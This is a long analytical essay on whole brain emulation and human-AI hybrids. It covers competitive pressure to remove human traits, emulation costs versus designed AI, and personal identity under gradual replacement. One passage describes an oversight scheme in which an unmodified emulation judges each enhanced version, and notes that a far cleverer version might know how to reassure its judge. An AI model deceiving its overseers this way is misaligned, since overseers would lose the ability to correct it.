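The adjustments he has in mind are mostly stronger versions of existing drugs. Some antidepressants already reduce sexual desire, and an employer could get the same effect by changing an emulation's code. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and an employer could apply them to only certain regions of an emulated brain. Side effects on the body would no longer matter. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies and reload any that went wrong. Worst of all, an employer might control a worker's reward system so that she wanted only to finish the task in front of her.

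Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and one with no humans in it. He isn't sure what it would mean to call these workers conscious. He expects emulations, if they come at all, to end up "effectively inhuman".

In this version, employers only have to turn some functions down and others up, which psychiatrists can already do crudely without knowing how the brain works. Nobody has to isolate a module and find a working substitute for it, so Alexander's argument would hold even if Bostrom's first premise were false. The result would be different, though, because the accountant would keep a human brain structure, and probably her memories, but lose much of her character.

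Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He accused Alexander of valuing people only for their leisure, and offered Alexander himself as the counterexample. Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and also wrote long, careful essays, and Hanson thought an economy of emulations would want many copies of him pretty much as he was. Hanson pointed out that people mostly admire workaholics, and he couldn't see why they should find no value in emulations equally devoted to work.

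Hanson is right that devotion to work, like a surgeon's absorption in an operation, doesn't make a mind less human. But unlike ordinary workaholics, the workers Alexander describes can't think about anything except work, and somebody else decides what they enjoy. Hanson's answer concerns productivity, as he thinks employers who made such workers would lose money.

Hanson points out that breaks make people more productive, and that this effect doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. Mind-wandering takes time from a task but helps people find hidden problems. An accountant on simulated stimulants might check four thousand invoices without a pause and never wonder why one supplier has no telephone number. Workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships, and love and sex can help with that. Human habits and brain modules exist because they once made our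 ancestors more competitive, so Hanson expects engineers to repair and repurpose them before discarding them.

This is a good argument against crude alterations, but it is a reason to keep each human trait only while that trait is useful enough to justify the resources it uses. Hanson says he is offering no long-term assurances and is talking about the early part of the era.

A comment below his post describes how the protection might gradually be lost. If researchers found a change that let an emulation do the same work with 10 percent less processing power, the improved emulation and its copies could take over a whole industry, and the researchers could charge 5 percent of the industry's wages for the licence. When copies of one improved worker can fill every post, even small improvements justify a great deal of research. Hanson's book suggests that useful changes to a mind would be rather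 few, so the comment and the book differ mainly over how many improvements there are to find.

### What would have to be true

Moravec's and Bostrom's arguments both depend on mental functions being separable, so that engineers can replace one without wrecking the rest. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* includes new mental modules and altered motivation among the advantages that digital minds, including uploads, might have over humans. These advantages explain why an upload would want to make such changes, but they don't show that she could. The evidence on separability, from brains and artificial networks, comes later. If only some functions are separable, competition would presumably replace those and leave the rest human.

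The argument also depends on competition being severe. Bostrom expects it to be because uploads can copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could double in days or less. Even if colonists spread through space in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only with the square of the time elapsed, and an exponentially growing population would eventually outgrow the supply. Average income would then fall until people could barely afford to make more copies. At that income, an upload couldn't keep a circuit that costs more to run than it earns.

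Without competitive pressure, human parts could last a long time as a luxury. Plenty of people today grow vegetables at a loss because they can afford to. Similarly, if a society limited copying or at least protected property, an upload with savings might keep the part of her emulated brain that does arithmetic because she enjoys using it.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which an upload who keeps her human parts could still be outcompeted. Minds like hers could lose their resources to rivals and die out, or they could survive but make up a shrinking share of the population and its wealth. Suppose that uploads who keep their human parts and uploads who outsource start with equal wealth, which grows by 4 percent a year for the first group and 5 percent for the second. After 300 years, the first group would be more than 100,000 times richer than at the start but would own about 5 percent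 of the total.

Bostrom regards both outcomes as disasters, because the outsourcers would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the shrinking group could keep its property indefinitely. Someone who only wants human minds to continue somewhere could be content with the second outcome if the law protected those minds.

### Changing what competition rewards

The last condition is that nobody coordinates to stop the process. Bostrom thinks this is the condition people could change, although his proposed remedy is drastic.

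Individual restraint wouldn't be enough, because uploads who restrained themselves would lose to those who didn't. Preventing the wrong kind of mind from appearing wouldn't work either. Uploads could avoid random errors by checking each copy against the original, but they couldn't predict every result of recombining modules or of ordinary learning. Besides, some people alive today would upload, copy themselves and happily outsource whatever they could.

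He proposes changing which minds thrive. A government could ban outsourcing, but that would be expensive, since by assumption outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many things. He prefers to tax it and subsidize what he calls "eudaemonic" minds, which are conscious and have interests of their own. Uploads would then outsource where the gains were largest, and the government would set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to flourish. Other minds might be very useful and could continue to exist, as long as they didn't crowd out the eudaemonic ones.

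Bostrom argues that eudaemonic minds might not survive on voluntary payments from those who value them, which an economist might suggest instead of a tax. More powerful minds might rob them, or lobby for laws that had the same effect. Values might also drift over the ages, with more minds losing their eudaemonic preferences than gaining them. And everyone who wants such minds to exist in the distant future has a reason to let others pay for them, as with any public good.

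A country couldn't do this alone. If it taxed outsourcing, it would produce less than its rivals and eventually have to give up the policy or lose its influence. It might give up the policy sooner if it foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could succeed, meaning a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. With no outside competitors, it could keep policies that reduced output.

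One reader discussing *Superintelligence 18* suggested a milder solution, in which the law would treat all the copies of a person as a single unit with one vote and a guaranteed income. Each unit could copy itself freely but would have to support the copies, so one unit's growth wouldn't impoverish another. A second reader replied that less efficient units would still have to defend their share against force, hacking, persuasion or politics by more efficient ones. The first reader had assumed a power strong enough to prevent such attacks, and the second pointed out that such a power would again be a singleton.

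To protect human parts in particular, a singleton would need to know what was inside each mind. Its tax inspectors couldn't tell from the accountant's work whether she did her own sums, so they would have to examine her code. The singleton would also have to decide whether she owes tax after a partial rewrite, such as when engineers replace her cerebellum with a program that does the same job with a hundredth of the computation. The inspectors would have to control copying too, because a single untaxed outsourcer could be copied a billion times within weeks.

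Enforcement would have to reach everywhere people went. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give every group of space colonists a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and pass that desire on to their descendants. This might work, but it would protect minds from alteration by fixing some of their motives in advance.

The accountant could get some protection on a smaller scale. In a footnote, Bostrom proposes "safety pacts", in which an upload gives someone she trusts the power to reverse changes she would not have approved beforehand. That could even be an earlier copy of herself. The accountant's unmodified copy could watch her try an executive module for a month and remove it if she stopped caring about her friends. The pact would guard against changes she comes to regret, but it wouldn't help her against a competitor who has no such pact.

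A tax that followed Bostrom's specification might do little to preserve what minds inherit from humans, since it would favour minds that are conscious and enjoy their lives, whatever they descend from. It could therefore favour a happy designed AI over a miserable emulation of a real person. To keep human brain structure in use, legislators would have to penalise replacing it even when the replacement made someone happier, and Bostrom offers no argument for doing that.

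He also acknowledges that the remedy, a singleton, might reduce the risk of a society with nobody in it but increase the risk of a permanent, oppressive world government. He leaves open what anyone should do now.

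## The case that hybrids lose to designed AI on cost and speed

Emulated people might never get the jobs they start with in Moravec's and Bostrom's scenarios, where they give up their human parts to stay employed. If an emulated brain costs far more to run than a designed AI and thinks far more slowly, employers have little reason to put one inside a hybrid. On this view, the possibility of hybrids doesn't make the outcome between emulations and designed AI less clear, because the emulated part makes a hybrid slower and more expensive than a purely designed rival.

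The most detailed figures for this view come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo that the user djbinder posted on 28 April 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. It examines whether emulations could reduce the risks from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning designed AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The only hybrids it covers are distilled and enhanced emulations, so any conclusions about other hybrids are inferences from its figures.

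The numbers are rough. The memo's author worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. According to djbinder, the ideas are the author's own and humans extensively edited the main text, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed computing estimates.

### What an emulated brain costs to run

The calculation assumes a fairly detailed model of the brain, which a computer updates 10,000 times for every simulated second. Each synapse needs about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 a second. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so together they need 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The 86 billion neurons add only 3 × 10¹⁷, so the total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

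The memo takes this figure from the data repository for the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and gives the unrounded entry as 1.39 × 10¹⁹. The multiplication is correct, but the model requires much more computation than usual. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the usual requirement at 1 to 10 million operations a second for a digital neuron and its synapses. A whole human brain would then need between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, at least 16 times less than the memo's figure.

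djbinder's estimate falls to a similar level if the program recalculates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all of the 10,000 updates change nothing at a given synapse and can be skipped. With this shortcut and less precise arithmetic, djbinder arrives at 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, even after adding the long-term learning that the original model leaves out.

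Memory then becomes the main expense. The computer has to store the current state of every synapse, whether or not it is active, and djbinder estimates that this takes 3 to 5 petabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, holds 80 gigabytes. The memo's range for one emulation is 10,000 to 40,000 of these chips. At the central estimate of 20,000 chips and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour.

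That central estimate is more optimistic than it looks, because it assumes the weakest synapses can be deleted. Storing the full 3.5 petabytes would take about 44,000 chips and cost about $80,000 an hour. Deleting those synapses reduces the number of chips to 20,000, but according to the appendix, nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations. On the other hand, Schons gives a range of 1 to 100 kilobytes of storage per neuron. At the bottom of both his ranges, an emulation would need only about 1,300 chips and cost $2,600 an hour, though nobody knows whether a model that simple would behave like the person.

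djbinder prices a senior office worker at $200 an hour. If an emulation runs at one to five times human speed, an hour's worth of its work costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much. Even the $2,600 version, running at human speed, costs 13 times as much as the office worker.

The gap with designed AI is wider. A copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies, or about 200 if future models need a hundred chips each. The memo also compares the cost of writing 2,000 words. An AI company charges a few cents, while the emulation needs several hours of work, which djbinder estimates costs about a million times as much. This comparison favors the AI because it counts only the finished words, and an AI may generate far more text while it researches and reasons. But even if the AI generated a thousand times as much text, the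 charge would be under $100.

The emulated part would therefore account for nearly all of a hybrid's cost. Suppose the accountant's designed modules need 16 chips and her emulated brain needs 20,000. The modules add less than a tenth of a percent to the cost of running her, so making them cheaper saves her employer almost nothing.

There also wouldn't be many of her. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together they could run 2,000 emulations, and 1 percent of them could run 20. An economy in which emulations do most of the work, as Hanson imagines, would need far more hardware or much cheaper emulations.

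### Why an emulation can't easily run faster

A neuron's next state depends on the signals it has just received, so the chips have to finish one update before they start the next. They have 100 microseconds for each update at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. In djbinder's set-up, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons, and calculating their state takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves 9 of the 20 for the synapses and for passing signals between chips. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough to calculate the neurons' state. So djbinder treats five times human speed as roughly the maximum.

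More chips would shorten the calculation at a higher price. But at a hundred times human speed, each update has to finish in one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to travel from one chip to another and back.

Nobody has reached even human speed. The Fudan group's simulation, which used simpler neurons than djbinder's model, took about ten hours to simulate five minutes. Schons blames the slow connections between its graphics processors. The memo's maximum of five times human speed would be 600 times faster than that run, so reaching it would require a great deal of progress in moving data between chips.

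This is also a problem for Hanson's idea that an emulation might spend a whole subjective lifetime on a single piece of software. At five times human speed, an emulation would take eight years to complete a forty-year career, and the designed AI it competes with would be very different by then.

A partial rewrite, such as replacing the accountant's cerebellum with a small program, might raise the limit. Calculating the neurons takes more than half of the 20 microseconds, and four-fifths of the neurons are in the cerebellum. Without them, that calculation might take 2 or 3 microseconds instead of 11, and she could perhaps run at ten times human speed or a little more. Her bill would fall by much less than four-fifths, because it depends mainly on synapses, and most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with few inputs.

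### A slow part in a fast mind

When the parts of a system have to wait for each other, the slowest part largely determines how fast the whole can go. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. As an illustration, suppose that an audit would take one person 1,000 hours and that every step depends on the one before. A hybrid does the audit. Its emulated part does a share *h* of the work, measured in human hours, at five times human speed. Its designed parts do the rest at 1,000 times human speed, which is a number chosen for the example and not a measurement. Compared with a person, the hybrid's speed is:

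speed = 1 / (h/5 + (1 − h)/1000)

| Share of the work done by the emulated part | Hours for the emulated part | Hours for the designed parts | Total hours | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 100.5 | about 10 times |
| 10% | 20 | 0.9 | 20.9 | about 48 times |
| 1% | 2 | 0.99 | 2.99 | about 334 times |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 times |

Even when the emulated part does only 1 percent of the work, it takes two-thirds of the hybrid's time, and a purely designed auditor finishes in a third of the time the hybrid needs. Faster AI increases the hybrid's relative disadvantage. If the designed parts sped up to 10,000 times human speed, the hybrid would need 2.1 hours and the purely designed auditor six minutes. The hybrid's owner would have a strong reason to give the last 1 percent to designed AI too, which is where Moravec and Bostrom expected competition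 to lead anyway.

Cost also counts against the hybrid. A living accountant would do that 1 percent in ten hours for $2,000, while the emulated accountant does it in two hours for $80,000. A client would have to be in a great hurry to pay an extra $78,000 to save eight hours.

The example assumes that the steps can't overlap. If the accountant could check one part of the audit while the designed parts worked on the next, or if several copies of her split the questions, the designed parts would spend less time waiting for her. Many clients also wouldn't care whether an audit took one hour or three. And the formula assumes that designed AI can do every step as well as she can, so it doesn't apply if her judgement catches frauds that the AI misses.

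### Distillation

Engineers might avoid this much computation through distillation, which means training a smaller network to reproduce what the emulation, or one region of it, does. A much smaller network might be enough. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would match the brain's cognitive work, which is hundreds of times less than even the reduced figure for an emulation. But Carlsmith estimated what some suitable program would need, and nobody knows whether distillation would find such a program.

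How well it works depends on what the smaller network can learn from. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, engineers can record every signal that enters and leaves a region, and running the emulation for a few seconds produces an enormous amount of training data. If they can only use the emulation's outward behaviour, such as what she says and does, the network learns far less from each second, so they have to run her for much longer.

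Training a network to imitate a few seconds of the emulation's behaviour should be the easy part. Engineers can run copies of the emulation in thousands of different situations at once, for a few seconds each, and train the network on the results. The memo's guess is that this wouldn't cost a huge amount compared with making the emulation.

Reproducing years of behaviour is much harder, because people change. An accountant who spends five years at a corrupt firm might become cynical, or she might resign in the second month and retrain as a teacher. To find out which, engineers may have to run the emulation through all five years in order. At djbinder's central price and maximum speed, one simulated year takes 73 days, costs about $70 million, and yields a single example of how a year might go. Running the emulation also makes a person live through years of experience to produce training data,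 which djbinder thinks may be seriously wrong.

The emulation may not be a reliable teacher over such periods either, because its behaviour could drift and the smaller network would copy the drift. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how neurons respond from one moment to the next, but they know much less about how synapses change over days. If engineers got the rules for those changes slightly wrong, djbinder expects the emulated person to drift as if she had been taking a drug for years, still recognisable but with different moods and habits of learning.

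Making the network cheap also conflicts with making it faithful. Much of the brain's computation has nothing to do with abstract thought, and a network that reproduced the accountant faithfully would reproduce a lot of that computation too. To match the price of designed AI, engineers would have to discard whatever doesn't help with audits, which might include her temper, her taste in music and the way her opinions change as she ages. People may disagree about whether a distilled region is still human-derived, but a hybrid made cheap this way keeps less of the emulation.

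### Cheaper chips, particular people and the law

The comparison with human wages may well not last, because computing gets cheaper. The memo's estimate assumes chips available now, but Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. If the price of computing halved every two years for twenty years, an hour of emulation would fall from $40,000 to about $40, and an emulated accountant could undercut a living one.

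Falling chip prices affect the comparison with designed AI less, because they make designed AI cheaper too. At the memo's central estimate, the emulation would still need over a thousand times as many chips as the designed AI. That ratio shrinks only if engineers find savings that help emulations in particular. One candidate is deleting weak synapses. Another is neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's architecture and which Schons thinks might run emulations more efficiently. Closing the gap would take a saving of over a thousandfold, which seems unlikely from either.

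Some work might need a particular person. A family business might want its late founder to settle a quarrel between her children, and a copy of someone else wouldn't do, however clever or cheap. The memo accepts that any case for emulations has to rest on something like a specific person's identity, values or way of reflecting. But while that person is alive, she can do the work herself at an ordinary wage and use AI tools for the rest. The demand would come mainly from people who want someone who has died, or many copies of one person at once. That could support a small, expensive trade in emulations, but one far short of doing most of the world's work.

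Governments could also restrain designed AI. A law that required a human-derived mind to approve every audit wouldn't help the emulated accountant much, since a living accountant could sign for $200 an hour. A moratorium on more advanced AI would help more, but it would have to last long enough for emulations to be developed. djbinder thinks the first human emulation would take at least six months, and probably more than a year, even if AGI did all the research. Laboratories would need to grow neurons for experiments, then scan a mouse brain and check that its emulation behaves like a mouse, before scanning a human brain.

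The memo gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all. If they are, it gives a 10 percent chance that world politics would allow a moratorium, so the chance of both is 1 percent. These are guesses based on little evidence, and they concern catastrophic risk rather than jobs. Someone who thinks governments are likely to stop AI development for a decade should give emulations much better odds.

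### Improving an emulation step by step

Some people hope that engineers could emulate someone trustworthy and gradually improve her until she was far more intelligent than any human but still had her original values. Such a hybrid would be worth having at almost any price. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version in which the emulation raises her own intelligence and then somehow prevents AGI from killing everyone.

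The post then argues against the research, on the grounds that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great but solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be quite bad, because engineers could use the partial results to build more capable designed AI. djbinder is less worried, because most advances behind current AI owe little to neuroscience. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

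But djbinder has another objection, which is that everyone else would have to stop improving designed AI while engineers improved the emulation, even though designed AI would already be better and easier to improve. djbinder also considers the changes themselves dangerous. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and a small variation in a single gene measurably affects how they think. Making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention, and engineers would probably find its effects harder to interpret in a brain than in a system whose architecture they chose. It is also unclear whether a decent person would stay decent in such strange circumstances.

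The natural safeguard is to make each change small and reversible and have the unmodified emulation judge every new version, as in Bostrom's safety pacts. This would catch a version that became cruel or confused. It would work less well later, when the emulation had to judge a mind far cleverer than itself that might know how to reassure it.

A better answer is to drop the assumption that the emulation herself must become the superintelligence. Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took roughly this view in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She grants that a world with emulations is not a stable end state, but suggests that emulations may help to build safe AI. Emulated researchers could do that work with few or no changes to their minds, so nobody would have to find out whether a greatly enhanced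 person keeps her values.

Running twenty emulations all year at $40,000 an hour each would cost about $7 billion, which a large government could pay if it believed humanity's survival was at stake. At five times human speed, they would do about 876,000 hours of work. Living researchers at $200 an hour could do the same amount of work for about $175 million, and they could start today. The emulations would be worth the extra money only if a few minds had to do the research in sequence, so that hiring more people couldn't speed it up.

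## The case that a person can take in designed parts and survive

An emulated person with enough savings could ignore the job market and become a hybrid for her own sake. She might want a better memory, or to follow what the AIs around her are discussing. Some writers regard this as growth, like getting an education. They think she could replace most of her mind with designed parts and still be the same person.

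The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that humans will merge with their machines and that human intelligence will become "increasingly nonbiological" and trillions of times more powerful. According to the philosopher Nicholas Agar in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), Kurzweil expects people to begin with implants that assist the brain, then replace the remaining neurons with chips as chips become better at each job.

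Kurzweil regards a person as a pattern, so he thinks the person continues. In a passage quoted in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), he compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond. He says even neurons replace all their molecules within a month.

The philosopher David Chalmers is more cautious. He sees four possible outcomes for people in a world of machines far more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. But in *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match such machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely, so he asks whether a person could survive doing so.

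### Replacing a brain one percent at a time

Chalmers begins with consciousness. He imagines a tiny robot that attaches to a neuron, learns how it responds to its inputs and then takes over its work. Robots like this gradually replace the whole brain. Each new component produces exactly the outputs the old one would have, so the result is what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph of the original. The person behaves just as she would have without the procedure and says she is conscious if asked.

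Her consciousness might vanish at one step, fade over many steps, or stay. If it vanished when the robots replaced one component, they could instead replace that component in ten smaller pieces, then divide whichever piece made it vanish, and so on. Either her consciousness would fade gradually, or replacing a single neuron would take her from full consciousness to none. Chalmers finds the second result extremely unlikely.

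The idea that consciousness would fade gradually has a different problem. Halfway through the replacement, the person might see only in black and white while insisting that the colours were as vivid as ever. She would be reasoning normally but be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers therefore concludes that by far the most plausible outcome is that consciousness stays.

That doesn't prove that she is the same person, since an identical twin could have exactly the same kind of experiences and still be someone else. For identity, Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with functionally identical circuits every month for 100 months. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

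1. In no month does replacing 1 percent turn Dave into someone else.
2. If no single month turns him into someone else, the whole series doesn't either.
3. So the fully replaced Dave is still Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity. If the Dave of January is the Dave of February, and the Dave of February is the Dave of March, then the Dave of January is the Dave of March. Someone who rejects the first premise has to say that 1 percent of a brain can make the difference between life and death. If the surgeons worked in smaller steps, the critic would eventually have to say that losing a single neuron can kill a person, even though people lose neurons all the time.

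Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons wouldn't interrupt his stream of consciousness, so the same stream would run from the first month to the last. Chalmers considers this continuity extremely strong grounds for saying that Dave survives.

He is less sure that a person survives having their brain scanned and a copy started. If the scan leaves the brain intact, biological Dave and digital Dave both exist, and the biological one seems to be Dave. Destroying the original shouldn't turn the copy into him. But if Dave survives replacement over years, he presumably survives it over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and replacement over seconds is hard to distinguish from instant replacement. Kurzweil faces the same dilemma in *Who am I + What am I*. He concludes that a copy of him is not him, but then notices that gradual replacement has the same result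 as making a copy and destroying the original.

In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 percent leaned towards saying that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact duplicate from new matter, and 31 percent leaned towards saying the person would die. Those who explain personal identity by psychology favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, while those who explain it by biology favoured death by 70 percent to 12.

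An emulated accountant could ask whether she would survive the addition of a designed module. She could ask this even if scanning had killed the woman whose brain it copied, and she were a new person with that woman's memories. Her brain would already be software, so the answer would depend on how far the module changed the way she thinks, and no longer on whether a person can survive the change from neurons to chips.

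### When the new part works better than the old one

Every step of Chalmers's argument assumes that the new part does exactly what the old part did. A rewritten cerebellum might come close to that, but a ledger module is meant to produce different outputs, so that the accountant adds faster and makes fewer mistakes.

The argument about consciousness loses its main support once outputs differ. Chalmers could rule out fading because the person's reports and behaviour stayed the same while her experience supposedly faded. An improved person behaves differently, so her experience might change too, and she might well notice. The argument gives no way to tell whether her experience would become richer or poorer.

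The first premise of the identity argument also becomes weaker, because 1 percent of a brain can have far more than 1 percent of the influence. If engineers replaced the small part of the accountant's brain that determines what she wants, her friends might notice a bigger change than if they replaced her whole visual system.

Functional copying leaves Dave thinking just as he did before, so even someone who distrusts the argument from small steps can see that his memories and character are all still there. Better modules change how he thinks, so only the chain of small steps connects the final mind to the first.

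Chalmers briefly considers whether people would survive an enhancement that gave them a "wholly different cognitive architecture". He thinks it reasonable to hold that the original person survives if engineers overhaul one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the stage before.

But a person can change enormously even if each stage is continuous with the last. Suppose each monthly upgrade preserves 98 percent of the accountant's remaining original memories, habits and preferences. After 100 months she has about 13 percent of the originals left, although no single month felt catastrophic.

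Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes two relations between stages of a life. Two stages are psychologically connected to the extent that direct links hold between them, such as a memory of an experience or an intention carried out later. They are psychologically continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them. Connectedness comes in degrees and can disappear while continuity remains. After 100 months, the accountant is fully continuous with her original self but only weakly connected to it.

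### Parfit's spectrum

Parfit imagined a series of operations, which he called the Combined Spectrum, to test whether there must be a sharp point at which a person ends. In each operation, surgeons replace some proportion of his cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. In the first, they replace almost none, and Parfit wakes up as himself. In the last, they replace them all, and the person who wakes up has Garbo's body, memories and character. In the middle cases, the person who wakes up is partly like each of them.

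If there is a sharp boundary, a difference of a few cells would determine whether Parfit lives or dies. The people on either side of it would look, think and remember almost exactly alike, and no test could reveal where it lay. Parfit found this very hard to believe. He concluded that in the middle cases the question "Is it still me?" has no answer beyond a description of how much of his body and mind remains.

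The Garbo series also shows a limit of the argument about Dave. Both proceed by very small steps, but Dave still seems to be Dave after full replacement, while the woman at the end of Parfit's series plainly isn't Parfit. So small steps alone can't preserve a person. Dave survives because every step keeps his way of thinking, and a long series of better modules may not keep it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Parfit's cases are separate operations, whereas the accountant lives through her changes one after another and can get used to each. She also isn't turning into somebody else who already exists. But the same reasoning suggests that there may be no single upgrade that kills her, even if hardly anything of her is left at the end.

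Chalmers objects that if gradual replacement kills Dave by degrees, the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might be killing everyone by degrees. This argument works for modules that function just like the originals, because they leave the mind as it was. It is weaker for better modules, which could change a person's opinions in a way that exchanging identical molecules does not.

A better defence of the growth view is that people also change greatly over ordinary lives. A woman of seventy has lost most of what she remembered and wanted at seven, and we still consider her the same person. If she survived that, the accountant could survive a comparable change over a comparable time. But how the change happens may also matter. The child changed mostly through experience, which she could think about and sometimes resist, while a module could change what the accountant wants without giving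 her any reason to want it.

If survival comes in degrees, the accountant need not treat each module as a choice between life and death. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological relations, not identity. She might then care a great deal about the hybrid she will be next year and rather less about the one she will be in a century, as many people already feel about themselves in old age. She would have reason to choose upgrades that keep what she values most and to spread out the others over time. But a pension fund would have to either pay her or stop, so lawyers would need to set a cutoff for survival even though Parfit thinks there isn't one.

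### When a tool becomes part of a mind

A designed part may not need to be inside the emulation to be part of the person. Andy Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include objects outside the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

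Clark and Chalmers don't count every object that someone consults as part of that person's mind. They count Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, rarely acts without it, can get the information easily, and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry at some time in the past, although they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

By these standards, the language model that lists unusual invoices for the accountant remains a tool, because she checks its list before she believes it. The ledger module meets the first three conditions, since its totals come to her automatically and she acts on them. It fails the fourth if it calculates totals she has never seen. An external ledger that she consulted in the same automatic way would be as much a part of her mind as one wired into her neurons. Whether something is a tool or a plug-in module would then depend more on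 trust and habit than on wiring.

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) consider how such aids affect survival. If a person's survival depends on her memories, a device that recovers forgotten ones could strengthen her identity, as Otto's notebook arguably does. But some philosophers, including Marya Schechtman, hold that a person must also be able to tell a coherent story of her own life. Turner and Schneider discuss SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck that takes pictures through the day, which people can edit into a visual diary. If a device arranges the story for its owner, her autobiography becomes more like a biography. They leave open whether this weakens her identity or merely helps her do what she would have done anyway.

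The extended mind thesis makes it easier to see how a person could take in designed parts, but it doesn't make those parts human-derived. Otto's notebook contained only what he had put there, whereas a module that forms its own judgements about which clients to trust would contribute much that never came from the accountant.

### Schneider's doubts about merging

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who merge with AI might destroy themselves without knowing it. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who adds one chip to improve her working memory, another some years later to connect her to the internet, and then more. "At what point will you even be you?" Schneider asks.

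Her book *Artificial You* (2019), from which the Nautilus article comes, distinguishes two dangers. If chips can't support consciousness, someone who replaces the parts of her brain responsible for it will end her conscious life, even if her body goes on talking. Even if they can, too many changes may leave a different conscious person in her place.

Schneider proposes a "chip test" for the first danger. Surgeons use a chip to replace tissue that contributes to consciousness, and researchers ask the patient whether any experience has been lost. If the patient has lost some, that kind of chip does not support consciousness.

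The test could detect a chip that works badly, but it is much less useful for a perfect one. A chip that sends the right signals to the rest of the brain will also produce the right reports, whether or not it contributes any experience. Agar gives the example of a person whose natural capacity for arithmetic is replaced by an implant. She would become aware of an answer, such as 25, just as before, and might not be able to tell whether the implant was thinking or only calculating. He compares replacing a brain this way to having Alzheimer's disease and a hidden assistant who supplies every forgotten name, so the patient never discovers the loss.

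Chalmers would reply that Agar's case is hard to take seriously because it requires a rational, attentive person to be wrong about nearly everything she experiences. He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally, few will doubt that they are conscious. He may be right that people will believe this, but that isn't much evidence that it's true. Agar warns that a machine's skill at convincing people proves little.

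Faster parts raise a worry that Chalmers's argument doesn't cover. Agar notes that the brain's quick processes, such as working out the path of a tennis ball, tend to be unconscious, and wonders whether thought above a certain speed can be conscious. Nobody knows whether there is such a limit, but if there is, the speed that makes a module better at its job could also remove part of the accountant's experience.

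Schneider's second danger depends on what a person is. On the brain-based view, a person is her brain and body, and can't move to another material. For those who believe in souls, the question is whether the soul would stay with the altered brain. If a person is a psychological pattern, she can move as long as the pattern survives. If the self is an illusion, there is no self to lose. Because no experiment seems able to show which theory is right, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the dispute to buyers, as drug companies disclose side effects. They also provisionally advise people to prefer biological enhancements to those that replace brain tissue.

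Schneider's main argument against the pattern view uses a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan he is still in the scanner, as ill as before, while an android with his memories begins its life. Both have his pattern, but they can't both be him. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern isn't enough for a person to survive, and suggests that the person may also need to follow a continuous path through space and time.

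Emulation has trouble meeting that requirement, because the copy starts up somewhere else. Gradual replacement meets it easily, because there is only ever one Dave and he never jumps from one place to another. So the objection counts much more against making the accountant's emulation than against adding modules to it afterwards. Parfit offers a different reply, that someone who divides in two can have what matters in survival in both branches, even though she can't be identical to both. The accountant could therefore hedge by leaving one copy of herself unmodified and upgrading another. On Parfit's view, she would have a future in each.

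### Whether anyone could stop halfway

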